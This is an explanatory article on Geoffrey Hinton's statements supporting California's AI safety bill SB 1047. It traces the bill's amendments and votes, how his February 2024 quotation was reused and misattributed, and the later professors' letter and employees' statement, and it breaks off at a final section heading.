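# Geoffrey Hinton's endorsement of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 as "a very sensible approach"

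## What SB 1047 would have done, and how it changed during 2024

In February 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, "takes a very sensible approach". His statement appeared in a press release from the state senator who wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September that year.

Hinton is a computer scientist who helped invent the methods for training neural networks that systems like ChatGPT rely on. He shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for that work. In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, after the veto of the bill.

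State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, was the author of SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are outside organisations that back it and help to shape it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an AI safety nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, whose director saw the bill partly as a check on a market that a few companies dominate.

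### The early bill, step by step

Under the text of 20 March, SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers of "covered models", according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or if standard benchmarks suggested that it would perform about as well as a model trained with that much computation. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February, his office put the cost of such a training run at over $100 million and said that no existing system was as powerful (*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*).

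Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a "hazardous capability" or would come close to having one, with a margin for safety and with allowance for changes that other people might make to the model afterwards. A capability was hazardous if it would make any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

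- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

In later versions, "critical harm" became the bill's main term for damage on this scale.

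A developer that could make the determination would have had to certify it under penalty of perjury and send it, with the reasons, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make it could train the model only with safeguards in place. It had to protect the model against theft and tampering and be able to shut it down completely, a requirement that both sides came to call the "kill switch". It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its testing procedures, put senior staff in charge of the protocol and give the Division a copy. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm still remained, the developer could not start training.

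Once training ended, the developer had to test what the model could do. If the results were good, it could make the determination then and file a certificate. Without a certificate, it needed reasonable safeguards against misuse before any release, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After that, the developer had to keep reviewing its safeguards as models grew more capable, file a yearly certificate signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that made a wrong determination in good faith stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

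The bill would have barred developers from preventing employees from taking concerns about violations to the state's Attorney General, or retaliating against those who did. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, ask what the computing was for, and keep records for seven years. The bill set the size of such a cluster at 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days.

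The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have asked a court for an injunction, damages, a full shutdown or deletion of the model, but only where harm had happened or was imminent. The Committee separately listed civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Courts could also have disregarded a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability.

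The Frontier Model Division would have been part of the state's Department of Technology. Besides reviewing certificates, it would have issued safety standards, accredited outside auditors, published anonymised incident reports and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The department would also have planned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. Wiener's office presented it as the part of the bill that would help startups and academic researchers, who rarely have access to computing on that scale.

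All this describes the March text, which came six weeks after Hinton's statement, but the core was the same in February. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, as the bill was first called, already required a safety determination before training. The law news site JD Supra reported the original threshold as 10^26 operations "in 2024", which could be read as tying the number to a single year. The Judiciary Committee explained that "in 2024" had remained in the March text through a drafting oversight, and that Wiener had agreed to strike it.

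### Ten rounds of amendment

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, five times in each house. FastDemocracy's copy of the official bill history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists the dates.

The spring changes mostly affected the bill's procedures. In an April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced "require" with "authorize", so the safety determination became an optional way for developers to avoid the heavier duties.

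The shutdown clause changed in June. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download had objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's machines, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li later argued that the clause would kill open-source AI. According to *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024), the amendment of 20 June limited the duty to derivative models, including unmodified copies, that the developer still controlled. Another phrase still applied the duty to "a covered model" without that limit, which left some doubt until the final amendments resolved it. Brookings was defending the bill against what it saw as false claims, but it conceded that the critics had some excuse on this point.

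The large changes came in mid-August. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had written to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. The Center for AI Safety, the sister organisation of one of the bill's sponsors, listed the main requests in its *AI Safety Newsletter #40*: no penalties before harm had happened or was imminent, no Frontier Model Division, no customer checks for large purchases of computing power, and no mention of perjury or other criminal penalties. The Committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others. Judging by Brookings' description of the final text, Anthropic got most of what it had asked for, but a version of the customer checks remained.

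The most important of these changes limited the Attorney General's power to sue. The earlier text let the state seek penalties from a developer for careless safety practices before anything had gone wrong, but the final text let it sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings judged that this significantly reduced the bill's power to protect the public, and that seems right. Penalties for neglecting a safety protocol give a company a reason to maintain it at all times, whereas liability after a catastrophe deters only companies that take the risk seriously beforehand and could still pay afterwards.

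The standard of care also changed. Just before the August amendments, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk. Some opponents read this as a demand for proof of safety, although the text expressly ruled out any need for certainty. The final version required "reasonable care" instead. Courts have applied that phrase to negligence for centuries, so companies would have had a better idea of what it meant, but Brookings expected the new standard to be somewhat less rigorous.

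An amendment removed the perjury provision, so lying to the state in a safety document would have brought ordinary civil liability. This probably mattered less than the argument over it suggested. Perjury in California requires a person to state as true something they know to be false, and prosecutors seldom charge it. The provision would not have covered developers who merely failed to foresee a misuse of their software, though the startup investor Y Combinator had promoted the idea that they could go to jail for this. The amendment did address a more modest worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision.

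The final bill replaced the Frontier Model Division with a smaller Board of Frontier Models, made up of experts, which would update the thresholds and issue technical guidance. It still required developers to follow a safety and security protocol and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. They also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and undergo a yearly outside audit. The final bill kept CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

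Amendments during the year also added a cost threshold to the definition of a covered model. In the final text, a model had to pass the computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, or trained it further on new data, took on the duties if it spent more than $10 million doing so. The cost threshold was added because computing gets cheaper. A threshold of 10^26 operations alone would have caught only the largest companies in 2024, but much smaller ones within some years. The fine-tuning rule addressed a gap in the 16 May version, which let a company rework another developer's model as heavily as it liked and leave the original developer with the liability.

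Hinton's name is on three documents from these months, each about a different version of the bill: the February statement, a letter of 7 August that he signed with three other professors, and a statement of 9 September by current and former employees of AI companies.

| Version of the bill (2024) | State of the text | Hinton's endorsement while it was current |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced 7 February | Safety determination required before training; threshold of 10^26 operations | February statement (8 February) |
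| Amended 20 March; 8, 16 and 30 April; 16 May; 5 and 20 June | Determination optional by April; shutdown duty narrowed on 20 June | None |
| Amended 3 July | Perjury, the Frontier Model Division and "reasonable assurance" still in the bill | August letter (7 August) |
| Amended 19 and 22 August | Civil liability, the Board of Frontier Models and "reasonable care" in their place; no suits before harm is imminent | None |
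| Enrolled 3 September (the final form, for the Governor) | As amended in August | September statement (9 September) |

Sources differ on the first date in the table, the day Wiener introduced the bill. The official history lists 7 February, while *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), by the law firm Akin, gives 8 February, the day he announced it.

### The votes

The bill met almost no resistance in the Legislature for its first four months. Three Senate committees passed it without a vote against, the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, and the first Assembly committee passed it unanimously. One member then voted against it in the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, and three did in Appropriations on 15 August. When the full Assembly voted on 28 August, the bill was considerably weaker than the version the Senate had passed, but it drew far more opposition. The official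 count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) is 48 to 16.

Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote again, which it did without debate on 29 August. Wiener took less than a minute to tell his colleagues that the amendments had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers", according to the transcript that CalMatters published as *Senate Floor*. The Senate approved the amended bill by 30 votes to 9, according to the official history, and the bill went to Newsom on 9 September.

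Wiener's office gave different totals, reporting the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the final Senate vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The totals probably differ because some legislators can add or change a vote after the result is announced, as long as the outcome stays the same. *Frequently Asked Questions About California Legislative Floor Actions* (Micheli, 2024) explains that any Assembly member may do this, but in the Senate only the President pro Tempore and the Republican leader may. One Assembly member switching from aye to no would turn 49 to 15 into 48 to 16, and one late aye from a Senate leader would turn the 29 to 9 that the chair read out into 30 to 9. This explanation is an inference, because the Assembly's journal records no such switch on SB 1047, though it does on several other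 bills that day. It also does not account for the Assembly vote of 45 to 15 given in Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024).

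## Hinton's February 2024 statement and the errors made in quoting it

Hinton's February statement is five sentences long. Senator Wiener's office printed it in the press release announcing SB 1047, as the first endorsement, under the label "Leading AI Scientists". The next was from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. Wiener's office introduced the two men as the most highly cited machine learning researchers in the world. Endorsements from startup founders, former defence officials and the bill's sponsors followed.

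### The statement, sentence by sentence

Hinton began by saying that forty years earlier he was training "the first version of the AI algorithms behind tools like ChatGPT", and that nobody at the time, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. That was the mid-1980s, when Hinton and others were working on backpropagation, a way of training a neural network by calculating how much each connection contributed to its errors. Developers still train the models behind ChatGPT this way.

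The opening showed readers why his opinion mattered. It also suggested that if the people who built this technology underestimated it so badly, nobody should be too sure about what comes next. Hinton did not state this argument for caution, which would have been slightly awkward for the bill, because the bill required developers to judge before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the February text closely and thought it would do more good than harm, wrote in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that a developer with a model worth training probably cannot know in advance that it is safe. Under the bill, a developer who could not tell could still train the model with safeguards.

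In his second sentence, Hinton contrasted the "incredible promise" of powerful AI systems with risks that "are also very real and should be taken extremely seriously". He did not name the risks or say how likely they were or when they might arrive. Elsewhere in the release, Wiener's office listed cyberattacks, new biological weapons and threats to critical infrastructure. Hinton may have meant those, or the possibility that people lose control of AI altogether, which he had often raised since leaving Google.

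Hinton's famous sentence came next: "SB 1047 takes a very sensible approach to balance those concerns." The "concerns" are the promise and the risks he had just mentioned. This is the only one of the five sentences that refers to the bill. "Approach" is a broad word, and Hinton did not describe the approach, so readers had to work it out from the bill, which put its main safety duties on the developers of a few very powerful models. It would be a stretch to read the sentence as approval of the 10^26 threshold, the Frontier Model Division or any other particular clause.

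In the fourth and most forceful sentence, Hinton said he was "still passionate" about AI's potential to save lives through science and medicine, but that "it's critical that we have legislation with real teeth to address the risks". He had left Google less than a year before to warn people about AI, and he used "still" to make clear that he had not turned against the technology.

Hinton plainly meant readers to take SB 1047 as a law with teeth, though he did not quite say so. Mowshowitz used the same word that month but was less sure. He noted that the fines were fairly limited and that the state's main remedy was a court order against a model, possibly including its deletion, and he worried that "there is not enough teeth here". Both men wanted the bill to pass, yet they could differ on whether the same version met Hinton's standard. Amendments in August made that standard harder to meet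 by stopping the state from suing before harm had happened or was imminent.

Finally, Hinton called California "a natural place for that to start", because AI had taken off there. This is a reason for California to act, but it does not settle whether a state should regulate AI in place of the federal government. Wiener's office argued separately in the same release that Congress was paralysed and that the future of President Biden's executive order on AI was in doubt. Mowshowitz said he was generally against California acting as though it were the federal government, even in a good cause. He also saw a possible trap in which the rules end up at the state level, where a determined company could escape them, and Congress never passes its own.

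### How much the statement commits Hinton to

Hinton made clear that the bill dealt with the risks of AI and that he supported it, but he named no provision, gave no probability of harm and answered no objection. Several other endorsers were more specific in statements no longer than his. Bengio said that AI systems above a certain capability level should be "properly tested", and called the bill a major step toward requirements he had recommended to legislators. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, talked about the theft of powerful models and welcomed the cybersecurity rules. Evan Conrad, who founded a company that sells computing power, liked the support for academic research and startups. A reader could work out a good part of the bill from these three statements.

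Hinton's silence about objections is easier to excuse, because hardly anyone had raised any yet. In February 2024, Wiener told the news site Semafor that he had expected people to start yelling at him, but "that has not happened". The policy writer Dean Ball did attack the bill within days of its introduction, arguing that it would effectively outlaw new open source AI models, but Hinton had already given his statement by then.

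None of this makes the statement insincere or careless. Short quotations for press releases are usually general, and Hinton later signed two more documents in favour of the bill. The February statement is good evidence that he supported SB 1047 from the day Wiener announced it and that he wanted binding law rather than voluntary promises, but it gives almost no help in judging whether a particular clause was wise.

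### Dating the quotation

The copy of the release on Wiener's website has no date, but it was probably issued on 8 February 2024. In it, Wiener's office wrote that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was launching its AI Safety Institute Consortium "today". The law firm Akin dated both that launch and Wiener's announcement to 8 February. The San Francisco Chronicle covered the bill that day in *Wiener launches bill to require testing AI tools for safety* (2024), and quoted Wiener and one of the sponsors in the same words as the release.

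A week later, on 15 February, the reporter Travis Gillmore quoted four of the statement's five sentences in *Legislation Introduced in California to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Gillmore, 2024), citing "a Feb. 8 press release". He left out the sentence that became famous, which contains the phrase "a very sensible approach". His article therefore confirms the date of the statement and the wording around the phrase, but it is not enough on its own to establish that the phrase was there in February.

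Mowshowitz's post responded to the bill's introduction and reproduced Wiener's announcement, in which the senator wrote that Hinton had called SB 1047 "a very sensible approach". Wiener was therefore using the phrase when he announced the bill, and there is no good reason to doubt that the release included it from the start.

Wiener's announcement also changed Hinton's wording in a way that could mislead. Hinton said that the bill takes a sensible approach to balancing AI's promise and its risks. In Wiener's version, he had praised its approach to balancing "these needs", just after a list of things the bill would do, including identity checks on customers of large computing clusters and a ban on price discrimination. Someone who read only the announcement could think that Hinton had weighed those measures and found the mix about right, but he had mentioned none of them.

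### The same words in August and after the veto

Wiener's office repeated all five sentences of the statement word for word on 28 August, when it announced that the Assembly had passed the bill, and again a day later, when it announced the final Senate vote. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, the office printed them once more in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The only change was in the introduction, which now called Hinton a "former AI lead at Google".

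By then the August amendments had considerably weakened the bill. Hinton's sentence is in the present tense, and none of the later releases mentions that he said it in February. A reader of the 28 August release would naturally assume he was praising the version the Assembly had just passed.

A neighbouring line shows that the office was reusing old text. In both late August releases, just above Hinton's words, the office wrote, "Today, Professor Bengio published an op-ed in Fortune in support of the bill." Bengio's article, *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), had appeared on 15 August, so "today" was two weeks out of date when the Senate voted. The office removed the word from the release about the veto but left Hinton's statement, directly below it, unchanged.

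The reuse affected news coverage. On 19 August, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) listed the major changes to the bill and then reported that Hinton had "praised the bill for its sensible approach". This order makes the praise look like a verdict on the amended text, but Hinton had given it more than six months earlier.

The reprints did not mislead readers about whether Hinton still wanted the bill to pass, since he signed a statement in favour of the final version on 9 September. But they do not show what he thought of the amendments, because the quotation predates them. In February he had asked for "real teeth", and legislators later weakened the bill. He may have thought the amended version still sensible, or merely better than nothing.

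### Three misattributions

Semafor misattributed some of Hinton's words to Senator Wiener. In *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*, last updated on 9 August 2024, Albergotti (2024) wrote that Wiener was adamant that SB 1047 allowed for innovation while dealing with safety. As evidence, he quoted the sentence about being "still passionate" about AI and wanting legislation with "real teeth", which he said came from Wiener "in a press release last month". Gillmore had quoted the same sentence under Hinton's name in February. In the next paragraph, Albergotti named Hinton as a signatory of the August letter, without realising that he had just quoted him.

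The mistake made the bill's support look narrower than it was. A call for tough legislation from a scientist who helped create the technology is more newsworthy than a politician's support for his own bill.

The layout of the releases may explain the error. Wiener's office split Hinton's statement into two quoted paragraphs and named him only at the start of the first. A journalist in a hurry who copied a sentence from the second could easily assume that Wiener was the speaker. This is an inference, but the sentence Albergotti quoted does come from the second paragraph. His reference to "last month" also suggests that the office had reprinted the statement in July.

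The news agency AFP made a different mistake on 24 August, when it reported that Hinton's words came from an op-ed in Fortune. Bengio alone wrote the op-ed, and it contains none of Hinton's five sentences. Hinton's name appears once on the page, in the author note at the bottom, as one of the people who shared the Turing Award with Bengio.

AFP's version made the endorsement seem weightier and more recent than it was. An op-ed is an extended argument published under its author's name, whereas Hinton had supplied a few lines for a senator's press release half a year earlier.

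The press releases probably caused this error too. In the late August versions, the line about Bengio's op-ed in Fortune comes immediately before "Of SB 1047, Professor Hinton, former AI lead at Google, said", and a quick reader could confuse the two. AFP's reporter cannot have relied on those releases, which came out a few days after the AFP story. But the word "today" must have been true when someone first wrote it, which suggests an earlier release from 15 August, the day Bengio's article appeared and the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill. Campus Technology mentioned Hinton's praise while covering that committee vote, so the earlier release probably already contained his statement. If Wiener's office had arranged the text in the same way, AFP's reporter would have found Hinton's words right below a mention of Fortune. This is probably what happened, though nothing proves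 it. The office had reason to promote the article, since Wiener's staff had helped to arrange it, according to a note Fortune printed below it.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, attributes "very sensible approach" to the letter of 7 August, but the phrase does not appear there. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation", "remarkably light-touch" and "an important and reasonable first step". Someone working from memory might confuse the last of these with "very sensible approach", because the two are close in meaning. Longterm Wiki cites a TIME article about the letter, which should have prompted a check because its author noted that Bengio and Hinton had supported the bill before they signed.

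Dating the phrase to August attributes it to Bengio, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who never used it. It also blurs a difference in meaning, since calling a bill a sensible balance suggests that it goes about as far as it should, while calling it the bare minimum suggests that a stronger law would be justified. Hinton could consistently believe both, but he said the first on his own in February and the second with the other three in August.

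### How to cite it

The quotation comes from Wiener's press release of 8 February 2024, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development...*, and the words are Hinton's alone. An accurate short version would be: "In February 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that SB 1047, as introduced, 'takes a very sensible approach' to balancing AI's promise and risks." Later releases repeat the quotation, but it dates from February. The August letter and the September statement are the sources for his support of later versions of the bill.

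## The August letter and the September employees' statement

On 7 August 2024, Hinton and three other professors sent a letter supporting SB 1047 to Governor Newsom, Senate president pro tempore Mike McGuire and Assembly speaker Robert Rivas. The other three were Yoshua Bengio; Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose textbook on AI is the standard one. They shared the letter first with TIME, which reported it that day with remarks from Bengio and Lessig but none from Hinton.

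Legislators could still change the bill when the professors wrote their August letter, because the Assembly Appropriations Committee did not vote on it until 15 August. The professors warned that removing the bill's basic measures would be "a historic mistake", so they were advising against weakening SB 1047 as well as against vetoing it.

### The argument of the letter

Bengio and colleagues supported their description of the bill as "the bare minimum" by listing what it left out. It had no licensing system, and companies did not need an agency's permission to train or release a model. Companies would assess the risks of their own models. They would also not face strict liability for a catastrophe, under which they would have to pay for the damage however careful they had been.

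All of this was true of the bill's 3 July text, the current version at the time. A developer would have written its own safety protocol and chosen its own tests, and it could have filed its first certificate of compliance up to 30 days after releasing a model. But the professors left out the stricter requirements, so someone who knew the bill only from their letter would have underestimated how strict it was. Company officers would have had to sign the compliance certificate under penalty of perjury, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2028, and no developer could have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

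The letter was much more specific about the risks than Hinton's February statement. The professors named attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of weapons, and said that AI agents able to act without human direction would make these dangers worse. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw "a real possibility" that some could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They gave no evidence for this beyond their own standing as experts, and experts were divided. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had been testing its models with specialists in biodefence and cybersecurity, gave better support two weeks later. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that this work pointed to serious misuse in the coming years, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years".

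The professors then gave five reasons why the bill would not hurt innovation or drive startups out of California:

- It applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. This was right for models trained from scratch, but the July text also covered a company that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that comes to about $30 million, still far beyond most startups in 2024. Legislators added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning later in August.
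- Large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures voluntarily. Opponents could reply that the law was then unnecessary. Anthropic had a good answer: some companies had no safety protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about whether it followed one.
- Europe and China had stricter rules. The letter contains no comparison to back this up.
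- The bill covered every developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. A company could escape only by giving up the world's fifth-largest economy. This is the best of the five, because it removes most of the reason to move.
- Safety checks would strengthen public confidence in AI, which companies need in order to succeed. That is plausible, but the professors offered no evidence for it.

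None of these reasons addresses the risk to startups that build on someone else's model. According to Kohler's (2024) summary in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Fei-Fei Li objected that small developers would avoid building on open models that might be shut down. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) likewise worried that startups and researchers would lose access to the most capable models. The bill could have these effects without placing any duties on startups, so the $100 million threshold does not address them. Bengio answered Li elsewhere, arguing that openly releasing a dangerous model could do irreversible harm.

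The professors also compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which governments and industry had made safe through deliberate effort, and complained that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more regulation than potentially catastrophic AI systems. The sandwich shop line is effective rhetoric but leaves out ordinary negligence law, which already applied to AI companies. The aircraft comparison is more useful, though Anthropic pointed out that detailed rules suit a mature industry like aerospace, where people know what works, while methods for making AI safe were still being researched. SB 1047 largely allowed for that difference by letting companies decide what their protocols contained.

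The professors especially praised the whistleblower protections, citing employees' accounts of "reckless" development at some leading companies. Under the July text, an employee could report a dangerous model to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner even if the employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill's other rules. One recent reason for such protections was that OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned, and had backed down only after a public outcry. Of the large developers the bill would have covered, Anthropic came closest to supporting it, but thought the protections were too broad and open to abuse.

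Finally, the professors said that they would prefer federal rules but that Congress was gridlocked. They added that the Supreme Court had weakened federal agencies by ending Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Some sceptics of the bill also thought Congress was unlikely to act. One was the law professor Mark Lemley, who in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" and doubted that the bill was worth its costs.

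### If the risks are science fiction

Some investors had dismissed the bill as a response to "science fiction scenarios". The professors replied that if the scenarios were fictional, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them".

This works for liability after a disaster. A company that is certain its models cannot help anyone build a weapon loses nothing by agreeing to pay if one of them does. But a developer would also have had to pay for the bill's tests, protocols and audits even if no harm occurred. Under the July text, the state could fine a company for breaking these rules even when nobody had been hurt. The maximum for a first fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, so it would be at least $10 million for a model trained from scratch.

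Legal uncertainty would also have cost companies money. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether it could ever be "reasonable" to go ahead with a model if the developer could not rule out that someone else would turn it into a weapon. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, complained that the cost threshold depended on the "average market price" of computing, which it thought developers could hardly determine. The Chamber exaggerated when it compared the bill to holding an engine maker automatically liable for any dangerous car, since the final text required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. Still, companies would have had to pay lawyers for advice on such questions long before a court settled any of them.

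Supporters replied that the added burden was small. Brookings argued that developers already owed the public reasonable care under existing law, so the bill mostly spelled out what that meant. This is only partly convincing, because negligence law normally applies after someone has been harmed and does not require a company to hire an auditor or publish a protocol. Anthropic's view carries more weight, because the company would have had to comply. It called the burden "feasible" and thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. But it was judging the amended bill, and it already had a protocol, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost a company without one.

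The professors' argument therefore fails as stated. A better one would weigh the costs against the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance cost a developer $1 million a year. A cyberattack without mass casualties had to do at least $500 million of damage to count as a critical harm, so the expense would be worth it if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.2 percentage points. That seems a low threshold to me for models this powerful, but anyone who thinks the chance is close to zero will disagree. The science fiction argument cannot succeed, as it was meant to, without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

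### The prediction about the following year

The professors said that removing the bill's basic measures would be a mistake, and predicted that this would become "even more evident within a year", once companies released the next generation of AI systems. Most of those measures survived the August amendments, but Newsom then vetoed the whole bill, so the prediction was tested.

More capable systems arrived when expected, and their developers treated them as more dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them. In July, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High capability" in biology and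 chemistry under its own safety policy. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, exactly a year after the letter.

Both companies acted as a precaution, because they could no longer confidently rule out the danger from their models. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 required the stricter protections. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for the classification.

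This supports the professors on the need for testing and precautions. By August 2025, two leading developers were spending money to contain the risk, so "science fiction" was a poor description of it. This is weaker evidence that California needed SB 1047 in particular, because both companies tested their models and added safeguards without it. The professors would presumably answer that a voluntary policy binds only the companies that choose to have one, and only for as long as they keep it.

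California's leaders eventually came somewhat closer to the professors' position. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, that he had signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

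### "Real teeth" and "light-touch"

In February, Hinton had asked for "legislation with real teeth". Six months later he signed a letter that called the same bill "remarkably light-touch". Both descriptions can be true, because a law can let companies decide how to meet a duty and still punish them severely for neglecting it. The July text roughly fit this pattern. Developers designed their own tests and didn't need anyone's permission, but they faced heavy fines and, in the worst cases, a court order to delete the model.

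The professors also called the bill light-touch only "relative to the scale of risks". Hinton thought those risks were enormous, so almost any law a legislature might pass would have looked light to him.

The phrase "light touch" may not have been Hinton's. Bengio used both "light touch" and "bare minimum" in his own op-ed a week later, and Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the senator calling the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure" in the same release that repeated Hinton's demand for legislation with teeth. The phrase was useful to supporters who needed to reassure wavering legislators. Hinton put his name to it, but the February statement is better evidence of how he would have described the bill himself.

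### The employees' statement

On 9 September, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies published a statement asking for SB 1047 to become law. The Legislature sent the bill to Newsom at 3 p.m. that day, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* quoted the employees' two main claims. The employees believed the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for the companies building those models to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place.

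The claim about feasibility was the more valuable one, because opponents kept saying the bill demanded the impossible and the employees knew how the companies worked. But Brookings, which defended the bill, conceded that it is hard to discover everything a large model can do and that good methods were still developing. A company can test for dangerous abilities without being able to prove that it has found them all. The final bill required only reasonable care, so the employees did not need to claim more than that testing was feasible.

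Reports differ on how many people signed. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gave 113, and Axios gave "around 120". At the end of the month, the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed more than 120 in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). People may have added their names after publication, or reporters may have counted the anonymous signatories differently.

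Thirty-seven of the 113 signatories worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, according to San Francisco Standard figures cited by Tech.co. Those companies employed thousands of people, so the signatures do not show what most staff thought, but some insiders felt strongly enough to contradict their employers. That took some courage at OpenAI, given how it had treated departing staff. Signing was less risky for others. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic, which had cautiously favoured the bill, and Robert Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, supported it.

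Hinton almost certainly signed the statement. Axios, which had the exclusive, listed him among the signatories as "formerly of Google Brain", and his years at Google made him eligible as a former employee. Two other sources leave some doubt. Tech.co named him as a supporter of the bill but not among the few signatories it listed. The sponsors counted him among the "over 70 academic researchers" who backed the bill, a separate group from the employees. Neither says that he did not sign, and he could belong to both groups.

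The sponsors' figure raises the possibility that Hinton signed a fourth document. In early September, a group of academics including Lessig had published their own letter, which admitted that the bill did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward". Axios did not name Hinton in connection with that letter. The sponsors may have counted every academic who had ever supported the bill, so their figure does not establish that he signed the letter.

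The September statement is the only one of Hinton's three known endorsements that came after the Legislature settled the final text, so it is the only direct evidence that he still wanted the bill after the August amendments. Those amendments removed much of the threat that developers would be punished before any harm occurred, though Anthropic noted that the Attorney General could still seek court orders then. They also made the bill stricter. Under the final text, yearly outside audits would have begun in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have had to publish their safety protocols with only sensitive details removed.

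The employees called the bill "a meaningful step forward", which is weaker praise than Hinton gave it in February. Someone who regretted the amendments could still sign that statement, and Hinton may have done so.

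## How supporters and opponents used Hinton's support, and the veto

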